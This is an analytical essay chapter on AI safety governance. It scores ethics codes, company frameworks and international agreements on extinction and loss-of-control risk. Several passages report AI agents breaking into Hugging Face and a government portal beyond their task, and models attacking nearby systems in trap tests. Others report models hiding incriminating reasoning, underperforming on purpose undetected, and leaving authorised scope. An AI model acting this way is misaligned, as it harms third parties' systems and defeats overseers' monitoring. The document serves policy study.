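A clinical trial of a new drug gives an idea of what rigour requires. The protocol might define liver damage as an enzyme level three times the normal limit, and put patients' safety ahead of finishing the trial. Doctors must stop giving the drug to anyone who reaches that level, a named investigator has to see that they do, and a regulator can close the trial if they don't. An ethical framework for AI should likewise have:

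1. defined terms, so that readers can tell which harms and systems it covers;
2. priorities, so that people know which principle wins when two conflict;
3. measurable triggers, so that people can agree when the time to act has come;
4. a responsible party, who has to act;
5. a consequence for breach, so that ignoring the framework costs something.

A framework can meet all five tests and still be wrong, for example by setting a precise limit far too high. People can at least discover and correct that mistake, whereas a vague framework is compatible with almost anything a company does.

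### Extinction and loss of control in the main codes

In January 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles. More than 1,500 people had signed them by the time CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, described the event. The last five are listed under "Longer-term Issues" in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, but none gives a date. Principle 19 warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The Stanford panel had made such an assumption four months earlier when it called superhuman robots probably impossible.

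Principle 21 of the Asilomar AI Principles requires efforts against AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", to be "commensurate with their expected impact". This is a rough rule for setting priorities, but it settles little until people agree on how likely extinction is. With a world population of 8 billion, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. People holding either estimate could sign the principle, but the first group would want a worldwide programme and the second perhaps a research grant. The principle also does not assign this work to anyone.

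Dan Weld of the University of Washington told the Future of Life Institute that he was happy to endorse principle 21 but uneasy about its implicit premise that existential risk has a significant probability. Most of the people interviewed took the principle to be about the longer term, but Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, mentioned an immediate risk, that AI agents find solutions their designers did not have in mind. California's legislature later repeated all 23 principles in a resolution, which LegiScan reproduces, but such a resolution does not bind companies.

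The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also sets technical standards, included a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in its 2016 and 2017 drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The first full edition, in 2019, has no such chapter. It makes human well-being a primary measure of success and tells creators to "guard against all potential misuses and risks". That principle gives an engineer with a limited budget no way to choose which risks to guard against.

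The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The revision calls for mechanisms to ensure that systems that risk "undue harm" or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". This provision directly addresses loss of control, and it applies to current chatbots as well as to any future superintelligence. But the OECD did not define undue harm, and its principles do not bind the countries that accept them.

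In 2021, 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It is firmer on human control, holding that as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems" and that a human should have the final say where a decision would be hard to reverse. The long-term concern it raises is that AI could challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency. The Recommendation asks governments to report on what they have done but sets no penalty for those that do nothing.

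*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, is the only one of the four later codes to name existential risk. In a passage on autonomous weapons, it reports that some AI researchers fear technology that could "threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and adds that this danger "demands serious attention". It leaves governments to decide what that attention involves. Its firmest demand, that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, concerns weapons and not the wider problem of controlling AI.

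In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what each principle meant and how to carry it out. The harms they described were mostly discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. Extinction was not among the common themes, which fits the London survey's finding that few researchers name it first. However, a count of themes can't show how well any one code handles its subject, and most of the 84 were written before language models became widely capable.

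A newer kind of code addresses AI models themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that these values frequently conflict. But the Model Spec also ranks whose instructions a model should follow and sets red lines, and the update left both largely unchanged. It therefore sets clearer priorities than the codes written for people. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

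### How safety policies turn principles into rules

Anthropic published the first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, other companies promised governments that they would publish policies too. The basic commitment is that a developer must have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, has the usual stages of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding which are acceptable.

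The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" creates an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards during development. For all three kinds, OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

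To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that it has. It can then order slower investigations, such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

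OpenAI's policy defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far short of extinction. Its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement comes closest to the long-standing fear of losing control of AI. One sign that a model had reached this threshold would be a generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI warns that its oversight might then fail to keep up. But the policy has no threshold for a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI lists this as a subject for research and says that the threat is not yet understood well enough to track.

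The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes "existential threats" among catastrophic risks but uses the term "in its plain meaning", with no number attached. Its threshold for automated research is more exact. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because AI systems are doing the research. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, effective computing power grows by a factor of 9 a year. At double the speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

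If METR was right in November that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, the company is at or near this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a brief AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic has activated part of its policy but does not specify which part. Anthropic would not have to stop if it crossed the threshold, but it plans to respond by logging all important AI development, testing its models' behaviour systematically, and having at least one outside expert review its published risk assessment.

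### From test to decision: GPT-6 Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

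*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence OpenAI then gathered. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it built one attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user of an operating system administrator rights.

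On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. The published evidence covers only a few pieces of software, and the policy does not specify how many systems count as "many", so the trigger is less measurable than it looks. Staff had to use judgment, and they reached the more expensive conclusion for the company.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its policy, which at that point requires a halt until the company has specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August after setting new security requirements. It could argue that these requirements were the missing Critical standard, and that the halt had therefore ended before it formally designated the model. Outsiders can't check this because the published policy contains no such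 standard.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August, saying the policy no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so it applied the old one to Astra.

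OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and monitored every use of the model with tools. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack nearby systems when its task was too hard. With the usual protections off, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

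A perfect score is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also pass. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also succeeded when testers told it to underperform on purpose without being caught, though OpenAI reports no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. Safety policies depend on tests, and these results make future tests harder to trust.

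The policy also does not address dangers the developer has not noticed. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. The monitoring OpenAI has required since the attack takes roughly 20% more computing, but it is a stronger safeguard than a threshold alone because it does not depend on anyone correctly predicting what a model can do.

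In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This suggests that OpenAI's safety process can stop a release, at least while the company is willing to accept that outcome.

### Companies that write their own rules

The main criticism of safety policies is that a company can change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Critics most often cite Anthropic. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. In February 2026 the company dropped that unconditional promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should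 do. Anthropic promises to follow the second, stricter set of measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Governments had done less than the company hoped. According to the research organisation RAND, the strictest level of security against theft is "currently not possible" and will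 probably need help from national security agencies.

The argument about rivals has some force, but every developer can use it, including the most reckless, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Since then, companies have paused on their own. OpenAI did so in August and again in September. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. These pauses suggest that a company can stop alone for weeks, but it is unknown whether one could stop for a year, as a serious problem may require.

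*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, defends the change on balance, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The honesty is a real gain, but it would have been a larger one if Anthropic had replaced the promise with something outsiders could enforce.

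Anthropic relies instead on public disclosure. It publishes goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched the combined efforts of all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that goal as completed on 6 October, nearly three months early. The company also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. But it revised the policy four more times between February and July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can improve it, but can also move it just as a model gets close, and an outsider who sees only the new wording may not be able to tell which has happened.

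The law now imposes a small penalty for breach. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic meets such requirements with a separate document. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complained that this document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If he is right, the document with legal force does not cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those steps are evidence of good intentions, but rules are most useful when a company fails to act on such intentions.

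### Outside evaluators

Developers began to let outsiders check more of their work in 2026. In September, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR's stay at Anthropic and the independent inquiry at OpenAI suggest that such access can reveal things the public could not otherwise learn, but the companies decided what the outsiders could publish. Outside reviewers can also support a company's conclusions, as when METR, according to thezvi, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

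An evaluator who can only report problems cannot stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. On 30 November, Amodei called for a law under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to that of employees, and regulators could block both releases and internal training. If legislators passed it, the law would supply a responsible party and a consequence, both of which the companies' own policies lack.

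A few hours later OpenAI published a different proposal. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor a model reliably. OpenAI suggests setting limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

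A shared number would make a good trigger, but Pachocki admits that perplexity has problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody else can verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

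### How the codes and policies score

The scores below are judgments and concern only extinction and loss of control. Several of the codes would score higher on privacy or discrimination.

| Framework | Defined terms | Priorities | Measurable triggers | Responsible party | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | No | Partly, by expected impact | No | No | No |
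| IEEE, 2019 edition | No | Partly, well-being comes first | No | Partly, "creators" | No |
| OECD principles, 2024 | Partly | No | No | Partly, by role | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | No | Partly, humans decide on life and death | No | Yes, member states | No, only reporting |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | No | Partly, human dignity comes first | No | Partly, whoever uses the AI | No |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Yes | Partly, rivals' conduct can lower the safeguards | Partly | Yes, its leadership | Internal action only |
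| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Partly | Yes, safeguards before training | Partly | Yes, the company | None from outside |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Partly | Partly, the strictest measures depend on rivals | Partly | Yes, the company | None from outside |

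## International agreements and bodies now in place

A developer that breaks its own safety policy faces little or no outside penalty. Governments could impose one, and since 2023 they have signed a series of international texts on advanced AI, but most are not legally binding. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials fine developers that neglect the largest risks.

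### Declarations, commitments, treaties and regulations

The consequences of ignoring these texts differ greatly, which news reports tend to hide by calling them all "agreements". For example, if an AI company ignored a rule that it should report dangerous incidents within five days, the consequences would depend on which text contained the rule.

In a declaration, governments jointly state that such reporting is important. A government that then does nothing may be embarrassed but has broken no law. In a voluntary commitment, companies promise to report, and the usual penalty for not reporting is bad publicity. In a treaty, states agree to make their companies report. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it (formally accept it, often after a vote in parliament), and signing it mainly signals an intention to ratify. In a regulation, a public authority orders companies to report and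 can punish those that don't. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member countries.

A binding agreement is not necessarily more demanding than a voluntary one. A treaty's obligations can be so vague that states can hardly fail to meet them, while a company can voluntarily promise something specific and expensive.

### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed on a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, and said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

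The signatories did not mention extinction, define catastrophe or suggest when one might happen, but they called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks better because AI was changing quickly and unpredictably. They therefore treated uncertainty as a reason to hurry, although people who call the danger long-term often use it to argue for waiting. But they promised very little. On the risks of frontier AI, they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and each country could decide what was appropriate.

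Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk, welcomed the Bletchley Declaration. He wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that it showed an international consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm if developers did not make safety a priority. That consensus was limited, since a government can agree that catastrophe is possible while thinking it very unlikely.

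South Korea and Britain held the second summit in May 2024. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the summit's themes as safety, innovation and inclusivity. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

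A separate statement by ministers was more specific about danger than anything from Bletchley. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without suitable safeguards. Examples included helping people make biological or chemical weapons and escaping human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work on proposals before the next summit, in France.

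France renamed that meeting the AI Action Summit. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement that dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. They praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, and adopted no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and criticised heavy regulation. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

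India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its New Delhi declaration, which is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper computing, training and scientific cooperation. The countries also called in general terms for AI to be secure and trustworthy, and supported voluntary measures. The United States endorsed the declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

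| Summit | United States | Britain | China | Catastrophic or severe harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes, "catastrophic" | Yes, "issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Yes, "severe risks" | Yes, evading human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Declined | Signed | No | No |
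| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | No |

All three countries signed together at the first and last summits, but the last text no longer named the specific dangers. One reason is that the membership had roughly tripled. Most of the new members don't build frontier models and have more immediate reason to worry about being unable to use them. Another reason is the change of government in Washington in January 2025.

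The summits in Paris and New Delhi turned away from catastrophic risk without any finding that it had shrunk. Researchers' median estimate of the danger rose between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys, though the later result came out too late for the governments there to know about it.

### The promise companies made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others joined later, as the UK government notes in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below those thresholds.

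No government has signed anything as strict. The first half of the promise also led several companies that had no safety policy in 2024 to write one. The second half is hard to test, since each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make its strictest measures depend on its rivals' conduct is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that it still judges the risks of its models acceptable, and nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule that judgment.

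At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the government did not answer directly and called the Seoul commitments "a historic first". Yoshua Bengio, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, called them an important step but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

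### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament. This became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

About a hundred independent experts contribute to each edition of the International AI Safety Report. More than thirty countries, along with the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, nominate members of a panel that comments on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and the other writers decide what goes in. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the better-known Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings afterwards.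 The AI report can be quicker and franker without this step, but governments can ignore it more easily. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

The report covers only general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it, and a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes. Someone would also have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so.

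On the first condition, the 2026 edition concludes that current systems fall short but are improving at relevant skills, such as working for longer without help. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The edition was completed months before the Hugging Face attack and the release of GPT-6 Astra, so its conclusions apply to the systems of late 2025.

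The International AI Safety Report presents a range of expert views on loss of control rather than a single probability. Some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Much of the disagreement is about how capable and autonomous future systems will be. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments between acting too early and acting too late, similar to the Collingridge dilemma, and leaves readers to resolve it. The report therefore does not prove that governments must act now, but they can no longer claim that specialists dismiss the danger.

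### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they are to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a form that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss such findings. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

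The panel covers some of the same topics as Bengio's report. It has the advantage that all 193 member states had a say in creating it, including many that were not at Bletchley. However, its scope is much wider, which leaves less room for loss of control alongside subjects such as health care and economic development.

The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. The vote doesn't stop American scientists from serving on the panel or American officials from reading its reports. But the panel can only write reports, and opposition to it from the country with most of the leading AI companies suggests that a UN body with real powers would meet strong resistance.

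The Dialogue has an equally modest task. The Assembly asked the Dialogue's chairs to summarise the discussion, and it postponed the search for "common understandings" between governments until 2027. Even those understandings would not oblige any state to act on AI.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. It adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden.

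The Convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council, have ratified it. It binds only the signatories that ratify it. States that ratify must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights and democratic processes. They must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but they may choose how and need not pass a law.

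The Convention's exemptions matter more for existential risk. The Convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development are also exempt until someone makes the system available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government would have to read that last condition broadly for the Convention to cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

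One provision that could apply to extreme dangers requires states to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights. Human extinction would certainly be incompatible with human rights, but states only have to consider a ban, and each state makes its own judgment. Enforcement consists of reporting to the other parties.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

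Of these measures, only the AI Act comes close to meeting all five tests of a rigorous framework. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but developers can calculate it before training ends and officials can check it.

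The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the developer fails to do so, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

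A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. It lists four risks that every developer of such a model must examine: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers must send the Commission's AI Office a report on these risks when they bring a model to market. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and two days to report that the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

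Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The Act leaves two gaps. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, though they must justify their decision to an official. The Act also exempts military use, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could dispute where the research exemption ends, because developers of models already on sale must consider risks that arise during development. But a company that kept its strongest system for its own research might never place it on the market, and some of the researchers who fear an intelligence explosion expect companies to do this.

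### The dialogue between the United States and China

The EU can exclude a product from its market, but most frontier models come from companies in the United States or China. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the Chinese and US governments had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their presidents met in Washington the same week.

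According to the Chinese account, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House account was similar but used the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence as researchers define it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term.

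Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's foreign ministry was more cautious, referring to keeping AI under human control but naming no limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, so Bessent's version would extend an existing understanding to many more operations. Neither government has explained what counts as involvement or how it would check the other's compliance.

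The officials' meeting was a separate event. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gave its date as 27 November, and on 24 November an article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it took place. It may have been held without publicity or postponed, and trade disputes could explain a delay. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who had led the first dialogue with Bessent, raised "serious concern" about new American restrictions in a call with him on 6 November. The official account of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), does not mention AI.

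The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement. AI agents from an American company could break into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and have to guess whether the US government had ordered it. A quick, credible explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

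For the planned AI incident channel between the US and China to work, officials in Washington would first have to know what had happened. OpenAI itself took days to connect its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to falsely blame a runaway agent.

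The two sides also have to define an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told VOA that they would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, has a more ambitious list for November that includes a shared scale of risks, a definition of serious loss of control, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for a side that fails to report. Bessent aimed to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

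### Whether contacts and evidence must come before rules

| Measure | Kind | Who is bound | To what | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit texts, 2023–2026 | Declarations | Nobody legally | Cooperation, and at Seoul the drafting of thresholds | None |
| Seoul company commitments | Voluntary commitment | Companies, by their own promise | Publishing thresholds and stopping if risks exceed them | Bad publicity |
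| International AI Safety Report | Scientific advice | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Bodies created by a UN resolution | The bodies themselves | Annual reports and meetings | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | States that ratify it, once in force | Protecting human rights and democracy from AI | Reports to other parties |
| EU AI Act | Regulation | Developers that supply the EU market | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
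| EU code of practice | Voluntary commitment | Companies that sign | Detailed ways of meeting the Act's duties | Through the Act |
| US–China dialogue | Parallel declarations | Neither country legally | Talks and an incident channel | None |

Critics say that these measures are weak, which is true of all except the EU's rules. They also say that the measures avoid the subject of extinction, which is only partly fair. None of the agreements mentions extinction, but the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the EU's code all address loss of control, the route to extinction that researchers discuss most. Leaving out the word may even help governments agree, since one that fears a hospital shutdown and one that fears the end of humanity can support the same rule.

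Defenders of non-binding agreements answer that governments need to share evidence and build some trust before they can write good binding rules. Their best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research and exchange information but set no limits on any gas. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, and governments tightened them in 1990. The EU's AI law, which now carries fines, is a smaller example. Its introductory text repeats, almost word for word, a phrase about unintended issues of control from the non-binding Bletchley Declaration of 2023. The EU had been working on the law since 2021, however, so Bletchley influenced its wording more than the decision to regulate.

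The failure to set the Seoul thresholds counts against the defenders. Twenty-seven governments had a scientific report, a list of dangers and a deadline, but they produced no thresholds at the next summit, in Paris. Lack of evidence was hardly the obstacle, because they had had the interim version of Bengio's report since May 2024, and the full edition appeared twelve days before the Paris summit. Weak first steps are a good reason for patience only while stronger ones follow, and the steps taken at the summits became weaker.

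The same reply is more convincing for the United States and China, which trust each other far less. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most their relationship allows, though he sees value in talks that build confidence. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

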